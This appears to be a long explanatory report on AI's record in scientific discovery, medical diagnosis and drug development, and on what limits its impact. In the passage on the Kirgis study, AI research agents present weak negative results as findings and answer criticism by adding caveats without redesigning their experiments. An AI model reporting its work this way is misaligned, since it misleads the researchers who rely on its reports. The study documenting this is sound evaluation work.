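A 2026 test of protein design had a better human comparison. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude models designed small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein, often the first step towards a drug. Two outside companies made and tested every design. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude's designs worked for 14 of the 15 targets with usable results. Anthropic says the designs matched or beat the best published ones.

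Anthropic took the targets from past public contests and test sets run by Adaptyv Bio, one of the two companies, so human entries were available for comparison. But according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, Claude had access to the entries in four of the six contests, although Anthropic told it not to start from existing designs. This makes the comparison not entirely fair to the humans. The task also suits AI because a laboratory can measure exactly how tightly two proteins bind.

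### Who found the enzyme?

In February 2026, Jonah Cool of Anthropic described AI agents as taking over slow analysis so that people could make the discoveries, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). By September, Anthropic was crediting Claude with a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists", in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

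The scientists asked Claude to search DNA databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, about 950 agents found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes, examined about 3,500 candidates and chose the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats next to one of these genes in a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and filed a report.

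Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, points out that the enzyme itself was already known. Anthropic claims that the new finding is the repeats and a partner gene beside them, which together resemble CRISPR. Its scientists did all the laboratory work and found that the repeats produce a series of short RNAs. They don't yet know what the system does or whether it can edit genes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Dario Amodei called the finding "preliminary" and said a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

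Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same system for four years and had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) and other outlets. He says he found the enzymes in 2022. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that his group later identified the RNAs using the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. None of this work was published, but he told elDiarioAR that Claude had access to his thesis, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*).

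Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. Mestre acknowledges he has no proof that his work reached the model. He told CNN by email that he thinks it is more likely that people guided the search to a greater extent than the word "autonomous" suggests, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

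If Mestre's work did not reach the model, the overlap is good evidence for Claude's ability, because its agents took 21 hours to find a pattern that a specialist group had thought worth years of study. If it did, the agents may have been partly remembering it. The public evidence can't settle this, but an independent auditor with access to the training data probably could. Either way, Claude did not do four years' work in a day, since much of the Copenhagen group's effort went into working out what the molecules are. Mestre says they belong to a known family called retrons and don't resemble CRISPR at all. If he is right, Claude found a real pattern but Anthropic's comparison with CRISPR is misleading.

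The scientists also helped by directing Claude to a family of enzymes that had already produced useful discoveries. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still sees "a real shift" in Claude having to judge for itself what was interesting. He adds that most of the work lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

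### Six days on an unpublished question

In computing research, an agent can run the experiments too. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a report published by OpenAI, describes eight early cases of agents working on scientific software. Peer reviewers for a 2025 conference workshop scored one of three submitted papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, above the acceptance threshold. Blind review is weak evidence, however, because a developer can submit many papers that took little effort to produce and report only the successes.

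In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used stricter judges. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, the AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and web access. Because the papers were unpublished, it could not look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

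The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to the authors' own, but they tested those ideas on small datasets, some made up for the purpose, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

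AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same faults. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the papers instead of redesigning the experiments. Adding more critics might not fix this, because the agents already had good criticism and failed to act on it.

Two papers are a very small sample. The judges knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. No human researchers attempted the same questions in six days for comparison. But the unspent budget suggests that time and money were not the main problem, and a second run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, failed in nearly all the same ways. The test would be worth repeating on the stronger models released since.

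### Who leads a quarter of Anthropic's research?

The companies' own measures look very different. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping train a smaller model. Kirgis and colleagues note that this contribution does not appear in the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model's abilities and risks.

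Anthropic's figure can be accurate even though the two papers were rejected. Much of AI research consists of making a program faster or a model's score higher, and agents have beaten human experts at several such tasks. A company can also give Claude the work Claude does best and leave the rest to people. The rise since February is large enough that it probably reflects a real change in how Anthropic works. But Claude's contribution to progress may not match its quarter share of the work, and someone else may have chosen the projects it leads.

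### Does AI have research taste?

Research taste is the ability to tell which questions, methods and results are worth pursuing. Critics say AI lacks it and only recombines known ideas. In each of the projects below, people chose the broad question.

| | Co-Scientist on leukaemia | Robin | Anthropic's enzyme search | Kirgis and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | People | People | People, but AI chose what to follow up | People |
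| Hypothesis | AI, then people chose which to test | AI | AI | AI |
| Design of the test | Both | Mostly AI | AI for the search, people for the laboratory | AI |
| Running it | People | People | AI for the search, people for the laboratory | AI |
| Interpretation | Mostly people | Mostly AI | Both | AI |
| Persuading peers | People | People | People | AI, without success |

The complaint about recombination is true of several results here, including the virus tails, but it is a weak objection because much good human science also consists of connecting facts that other people have published.

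The complaint about taste has better support. One of the original authors gave an agent's paper 3 out of 4 for originality but only 2 for significance. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues found that experts rated research ideas from a Claude model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. The following year they had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and didn't tell reviewers which ideas came from AI. Once reviewers could see the results, scores for the AI ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared. Its ideas had looked better than they turned out to be. That model is now old, and Claude's choice of the enzyme suggests that newer models may have better taste, at least when searching for oddities in data.

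A funding agency could test whether AI systems propose research questions as well as experts do. It would collect questions from AI systems and from experts in the same field, register them all in advance, and assign them at random to teams that don't know who proposed them. Every project would get the same budget. Some years later, the agency would count how many projects of each kind had produced results that other scientists used. If 20% of the experts' questions and 30% of the AI's succeeded, the agency would need about 290 projects of each kind to detect the difference reliably. That would be affordable in computing research, where an agent can attempt a question for a few thousand dollars, but very expensive in biology.

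## How does AI compare with doctors, and has it produced new treatments?

AI systems now diagnose difficult written cases more accurately than doctors do, at least when the doctors are generalists working alone. There is much less evidence that AI makes real patients healthier. New treatments take longer to develop, and by October 2026 no drug designed by AI had received full approval in the United States.

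### How a sequential diagnosis test works

Real patients, unlike exam questions, don't arrive with all the relevant findings written down. To imitate this, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of game:

1. The player, who can be a doctor or an AI system, reads two or three sentences about the patient.
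2. The player asks questions, orders specific tests or commits to a diagnosis.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper, which has the full case file, reveals only what the player asked for. If the published case doesn't mention a test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was a wrong turn.
4. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, since the treatment would be largely the same.
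5. The program adds up the cost, at $300 for each visit plus the price of every test.

Without the last step, a player could order every available scan. Nori and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, also built a harness called MAI-DxO, in which one model simulates a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a list of the most likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests.

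In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the harness, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the harness, the panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
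|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, on a budget | 80% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 86% | $7,184 |

### How much did the doctors' handicap matter?

The 21 doctors in Microsoft's 2025 study had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists. Nori and colleagues asked them not to use search engines, online medical references or language models, partly because a search could have turned up the published case and its answer. The doctors spent about 12 minutes on each case, and the best got 41% right.

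*Science* published a new version of the study on 22 October 2026. According to KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO*, doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with them, while MAI-DxO scored about 83%. The lack of references therefore explains 14 points of the roughly 61-point gap, or less than a quarter.

The harness, MAI-DxO, also added little to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 78.9% without the harness and only about four points more with it, though the harness cut the estimated cost by some $3,000 a case. It helped weaker models much more, raising Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46% to nearly 69%.

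A bigger problem is that the comparison didn't include specialists or teams, who would normally handle cases like these, as UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out. The answer key came from published hospital cases, so in that sense hospitals solved all 304, though they had more than 12 minutes and the journal has little reason to publish unsolved cases. The study is therefore good evidence that AI outperforms a lone generalist on unusual cases, but it provides no evidence that AI outperforms a hospital.

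None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so the test can't measure how often an AI system would diagnose a disease that a patient doesn't have. That error rate matters a great deal in a clinic where most patients don't have a rare disease.

### Real emergency records

The 2026 version also used de-identified emergency department records, which are closer to ordinary practice, though the test was still a simulation. MAI-DxO got 80% right and the doctors got 47%. GPT-5 without the harness did about as well as MAI-DxO.

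Another study in *Science*, published in April 2026, compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced doctors on the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (sample size from Black Enterprise's *Emergency Room Study Reveals AI Outperformed Doctors*). The model used the same electronic records the doctors had at the time, which were incomplete and cluttered. When patients arrived, it identified the exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the doctors, according to SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests*. By the time patients were ready for admission, the model was right about 82% of the time and the doctors 79% and 70%.

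The model beat the better doctor by about nine of the 76 cases on arrival and about two at admission. The lead at admission is negligible, and the lead on arrival could plausibly be luck. Two doctors are also a very small sample. But o1 dates from 2024, and a few years earlier it would have been remarkable for any model just to match experienced doctors on messy records.

The model read only text, while a doctor also sees how ill the patient looks. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

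### Talking to the patient

Models look much weaker in some tests where information arrives through a conversation. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by giving them growing portions of conversations between a nurse and a patient and asking how urgent each case was. Scores measured agreement with the correct urgency level, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and larger errors counted for more. Three clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.93, while the best model scored 0.295. Models did considerably better when given a completed record.

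The models stuck to the complaint the patient mentioned first and failed to revise their view as more evidence came in. That seems to conflict with Microsoft's results, in which models also received information piece by piece, possibly because the models in Microsoft's test chose their own questions, while these had to follow someone else's. Most of the conversations in this study were written by a language model, so they may not have sounded much like real ones.

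Results in psychiatry are similar. *MentalHospital* (2026) compares 12 models with 8 experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated encounters. On objective measures of competence, the best model built for medicine trailed the trainees by 27 percentage points and the experts by 37. But the best models scored higher than the experts on expressed empathy and on the suitability of their treatment plans.

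Google DeepMind tested an "AI co-clinician" that can see and hear, using a simulation with 120 video appointments in which doctors played the patients. It corrected one patient's inhaler technique, but experienced doctors did better overall, especially at spotting warning signs and guiding physical examinations, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*.

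Real patients are a better test than actors. Between April and November 2025, researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess had patients chat in writing with another Google system, AMIE, before an appointment for a new problem. Of the 114 people who enrolled, 98 completed both the chat and the appointment. A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the doctors didn't have to stop any of the 98 conversations, though they noted one invented statement and clarified something in five.

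None of the 98 conversations was stopped, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean many dangerous conversations in a large health service. The clinic had also screened out emergencies. AMIE ranked the eventual diagnosis first in 56% of cases and among its top seven in 90%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AI found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The comparison was unequal because the doctors, unlike AMIE, had full medical records and could examine the patient.

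The AMIE study showed that a supervised system can take a medical history acceptably. It was not designed to show whether patients got better, and it had no comparison group of patients who did not use the chatbot.

### Does AI improve care?

The largest field study of a language model in ordinary care, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. About half of the clinicians had access to AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to review their notes during the visit but left every decision to them. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for advice and red for a safety concern that the clinician had to read before continuing.

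Independent doctors then reviewed records of the visits for mistakes. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, reviewers found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. A hospital with fewer errors to begin with might gain much less.

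In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out a benefit, since most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, and reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 24,000 answered calls in each group. The evidence of benefit therefore comes from written records, where a tool that reminds clinicians to document more could also make their care look better than it was. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

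Making the tool part of the routine also mattered. Clinicians had to ask an earlier version for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. They also seem to have learned from the new version's warnings, as the share of their visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

The strongest randomised evidence from 2026 concerns a specialised system. Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to have their breast scans read either by two radiologists or with the help of AI. The software sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist could read most of them and two could read the riskiest. Over the next two years, doctors found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening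 was not worse by more than an agreed margin. In an earlier analysis, AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

This is much better evidence than a score on written cases, because a missed cancer eventually becomes apparent whatever the software or the radiologist reported. It doesn't transfer to general AI systems, though, since the software learned one task from a huge number of scans with known outcomes.

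### Why did people do worse than their chatbot?

Andrew Bean and colleagues tested how well people use chatbots for medical advice without a doctor to correct either the person or the chatbot. In their Oxford-led trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, they gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a young man who develops a terrible headache on a night out, and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some participants were randomly assigned to use one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would use at home, usually a search engine.

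| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than those without. Their conversations went wrong in several places:

- Users left out important details, often because they didn't know which details mattered.
- The models responded very differently to small changes in wording. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was told to get emergency help.
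- The models usually mentioned a relevant condition at some point, but alongside wrong ones, and users couldn't tell which to believe.

The results were much better when the researchers replaced the real users with a language model playing the patient. This casts some doubt on every test that uses simulated patients. Microsoft's gatekeeper, for example, answers in precise clinical language and never forgets a symptom.

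Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Many of the doctors seem to have used it like a search engine, or to have kept their first opinion when its answer differed.

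All of these models are at least two years old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. AMIE's results with real patients suggest this, because it was built to lead the conversation, so a better interface might close much of the gap. Until someone repeats the Oxford trial with current models, a chatbot's score on a medical exam is a poor guide to how well it advises the public.

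### Following one drug: rentosertib

The best-documented attempt to develop a new treatment with AI is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease scars the lungs for unknown reasons and usually kills within a few years. One AI system searched biological data and publications for a protein that might drive the scarring, and picked an enzyme called TNIK. Another proposed molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested them.

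According to Singh's *AI in drug discovery* (2026), the company had a candidate ready for formal safety testing 18 months after identifying the target, while traditional methods would take three or four years. Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *IPF treatment ISM001-055 safe, improves lung function, data show* reports that the candidate reduced scarring in mice and that healthy volunteers in New Zealand and China tolerated it well in two phase 1 trials.

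Phase 2a, a first small test in patients, came next. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 71 patients. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* explains that patients at 21 sites in China received either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for three months. Each group had only about 18 patients.

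The trial mainly tested safety, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar rates of adverse events in all four groups. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath, which normally declines as the disease progresses. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 ml on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml on placebo (95% confidence interval from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6).

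The difference between the two averages is about 119 ml. Combining the published ranges gives a rough 95% range of −11 to 248 ml for that difference, which just includes no effect. The result is promising, especially since higher doses appeared to work better, but a trial this small can't establish that the drug works. Three months is also short for a disease that progresses over years. According to AJMC, the quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive. Insilico ran the programme and its staff helped write the paper, which is normal in drug development but is another reason to want a larger trial.

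### How many AI-designed drugs have reached patients?

By a strict count, none has. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The total depends on what counts as an AI drug, however, and three cases come close:

- **Zasocitinib**, a pill for psoriasis, has passed phase 3, the large trials that normally come before approval, and the agency's decision is due in early 2027. Its discoverers at the company Nimbus combined machine learning with simulations based on physics, so whether AI discovered it is a matter of dispute.
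- **Mprosevir**, a Chinese treatment for COVID-19, received conditional approval in China. Chemists screened 49 billion compounds in the laboratory and found just over 100 promising ones. An AI model narrowed these to nine, of which six worked well, Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports. This saved time, but AI was choosing from a shortlist that a laboratory technique had already produced.
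- **Baricitinib** was an arthritis drug until the British company BenevolentAI used its software in early 2020 to identify it as a possible COVID-19 treatment. Large trials later found that it reduced deaths, and the American regulator approved this use in 2022. AI helped find a real treatment here, but it didn't design the drug.

Companies that rely on AI may also be getting more of their drugs through phase 2, the middle stage of testing. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of their drugs advance, compared with 29% across the industry, but the data are limited. If the 45% came from 20 drugs, for instance, companies with no advantage would do at least that well by chance about 9% of the time. Each company also decides whether to continue with a drug, and an optimistic one may advance a drug that a more cautious one would drop.

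Most of the AI used to find these drugs was specialised. Insilico used software built for choosing targets and generating molecules, and BenevolentAI searched a database of links between drugs, genes and diseases. AlphaFold's predictions help chemists see where on a protein a molecule might attach. In 2023 Insilico used an AlphaFold prediction to find a molecule that bound a protein linked to liver cancer, after making only seven compounds. But chemists can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it will help a patient, and many drugs fail because blocking their target doesn't help.

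That question is closer to the open-ended reasoning that developers promise from general AI systems, which can read the whole literature on a disease and analyse its causes. So far, these systems' best-known suggestions, such as the leukaemia drugs Co-Scientist proposed, have been tested mainly on cells in a dish.

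## What limits results once the reasoning is good enough?

Better reasoning speeds up medicine or statecraft only where reasoning is the bottleneck. If an AI system thought of a perfect cancer drug today, chemists would still have to make it, patients would have to take it for months or years, and regulators would have to review the results.

### Amodei's five limits

Amodei, who expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10, also gives a careful account of what would slow it down. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. He suggests asking in the same way how much extra intelligence is worth on a given task when nothing else changes, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". He lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

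- The outside world runs at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, human trials take years, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than today's computers in the motion of three bodies under gravity.
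- People and institutions get in the way, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws don't bend. Computation, for example, needs a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases.

He expects most of these limits to loosen over time. A clever enough system could help build a bigger particle accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals. This is plausible, but people would still have to build the accelerator and check the new method against results from live animals before relying on it.

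The limits also explain why he predicts a tenfold speed-up in biology rather than a hundredfold one. Many projects can run side by side, but each has steps that must happen in order. He is therefore open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would take a huge number of parallel projects. But he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because long chains of experiments would have to work the first time.

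### A drug that takes ten years

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and two of those years go on reasoning, such as choosing a target and designing a molecule. If AI makes the reasoning ten times faster, the drug takes 8.2 years. If the reasoning takes no time at all, the drug still takes eight years, a speed-up of 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. The general rule, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

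If reasoning takes up 20% of a project's time, faster reasoning can make the whole project at most 1.25 times as fast. Insilico's reported saving of about two years on rentosertib is a speed-up of roughly this size.

But the calculation assumes that AI picks the same drugs people would have, only sooner. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If a company starts ten programmes and better reasoning raises the number of successes from one to two, its output doubles even if every programme takes as long as before. With the time saving as well, it gets two drugs every eight years instead of one every ten, or 2.5 times as many per year.

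Drugs that work well can also get through trials faster. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to detect a rise in survival from 50% to 55%, but only about 90 to detect a rise from 50% to 70%. He points out that the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 won approval in nine months, though the emergency also sped up the process. A trial that measures survival after five years will still take at least five years, however few patients it needs.

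The potential gain from AI in drug development depends much more on whether it can pick better drugs than on how fast it reasons. The evidence that it can is thin, since the higher success rate of AI-focused companies in mid-stage trials could still be luck. Choosing better drugs may also require data that nobody has collected yet.

### What is scarce in a foreign ministry?

A government trying to end a war needs secret information, authority, its allies' trust and, if the first attempt fails, a chance to try again. Better reasoning does not directly supply any of these, though it may help the government obtain or use them.

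Woodrow Wilson spent months in Paris in 1919 negotiating the treaty that created the League of Nations, but the US Senate refused to ratify it. He lacked the authority to commit his country, and a better-drafted treaty would not have given it to him. But a shrewd adviser might have told him to take leading senators to Paris, or to accept some of their conditions afterwards. This fits Amodei's view that intelligence can sometimes get around the other limits.

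Results can depend on trust, which is slow to build. When Dean Acheson went to Paris in October 1962 to brief Charles de Gaulle on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, de Gaulle reportedly said he didn't need to see the photographs because President Kennedy's word was enough. An AI system could advise a government on how to earn that kind of trust, but the government would still have to behave well for years.

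Slow institutions can also be useful. A treaty that a parliament has approved is more believable because it is harder to reverse. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who imagine AGI dissolving human institutions and leaving only progress. In diplomacy, dissolving those institutions would give countries less reason to believe each other's promises.

Opportunities for repeated trial and error may be the hardest thing to supply. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that advancing social and scientific knowledge will probably require AI to interact with people and organisations, or even experiment on them, in areas from drug testing to economic policy. They think societies probably won't let developers scale up such experiments quickly, and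 shouldn't.

As in drug development, the biggest gain in statecraft would come from avoiding failures, because preventing one war is worth more than writing memos faster. But unlike a drug company, which eventually learns which of its candidates failed, a ministry may never learn whether good advice prevented a war.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Laboratory science also takes practical skill. Amodei imagines AI telling people which experiments to run. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI can help people who have never learned to run them, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work alone on a series of biology tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A randomly chosen half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading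 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The main measure was how many people completed the core series of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant, even though leading models were already beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. A likely reason is that much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't easily put it into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

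The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. The study is decent evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but not against a modest one.

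Teaching novices who have no other teacher is also a hard test for AI. In Anthropic's enzyme search, experienced biologists did the laboratory work, so Claude didn't have to teach anyone. The trial with novices therefore provides little evidence about what AI can do for a well-staffed laboratory. It does suggest that people trained to run experiments could become scarce if AI greatly increased the number worth running.

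### Is there room above the best humans?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the best human forecasters may already be close to the limit of accuracy. In chess, computers can far outperform people because people are slow. In many other tasks, they argue, most remaining mistakes come from chance, and they call this "irreducible error". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

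Their doubts about political prediction go back to earlier work. Kapoor told the Carnegie Endowment that the two of them had found major flaws in research that used machine learning to predict civil wars.

AI's near tie with top forecasters in the 2026 contests doesn't settle the argument, because AI would have to reach the human level whether it was about to stop there or go far beyond it. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' score as a reference point that AI may exceed. Alexander calls forecasting "a great test case" for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and wrote in July 2026 that the answer should be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

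Daniel Reeves expects AI forecasting to level off only slightly above the best people. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. A 2010 study he helped run found that prediction markets were only 3% to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models at forecasting sports results and film revenues.

Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately make matches hard to predict by keeping teams evenly matched. In the sports data, the best forecasts improved on a 50% guess by about 0.04 on the Brier score. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, improve on it by about 0.13. People can therefore already predict world events much better than the sports study would suggest.

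Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go well beyond the best people, but he estimates that the practical gains would be small. Suppose a market of strong forecasters gives an event a 50% chance, and the event then happens. If AI's eventual lead over people is like the lead of prediction markets over simple models, the best possible AI would have given the event a 54% chance on average. If it is like the lead of chess programs over grandmasters, the figure would have been about 62%. For a well-calibrated forecaster, this would reduce the Brier score on such questions from 0.25 to between 0.19 and 0.23. As Alexander admits, these are only analogies, and the true limit could be quite different.

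The dispute is therefore partly about the word "meaningfully". A difference of four percentage points could make a trader rich without changing a foreign minister's decision. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as false or soon to be false. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. Khoja may be right about "most" even if AI only ties with superforecasters, because superforecasters are better than most trained people.

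The persuasion prediction looks shakier, since AI has raised far more money from donors than professional canvassers did. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily, so persuading someone to donate doesn't show that AI could persuade them to do something dangerous.

Reeves also thinks forecasting is a poor test of the wider theory. He expects AI to become far better than people at most things, but not at forecasting. If AI failed to beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game decided entirely by luck, that would not be evidence about its other abilities. The mathematical results support him, because luck plays no part in whether a proof is valid. Strategy probably falls in between, because chance limits how well anyone can predict a war but does not obviously limit how well they can find ways to avoid one.

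### Forty years to use electricity

Even a system with excellent judgement changes nothing until people use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. Narayanan told Persuasion that AI might transform society as much as electricity did. But for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how people worked.

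Caution also slows adoption, often for good reason. The American company Epic built a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic's own tests suggested it was accurate, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases doctors had already spotted.

Adoption inside the AI companies has been much faster, judging by OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on how much research work they give to agents. But their staff know the tools well and do most of their work on computers. Hospitals and ministries seem more like the old factories. Staff at the Kenyan clinics, for example, didn't use their AI tool in many visits until it became part of the routine.

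Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a paper in February 2026 that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). In May, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900 (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). Google wrote that the prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines" long. Specifying exactly what one wants can be a large part of the work, and in statecraft people may not agree on what they want.

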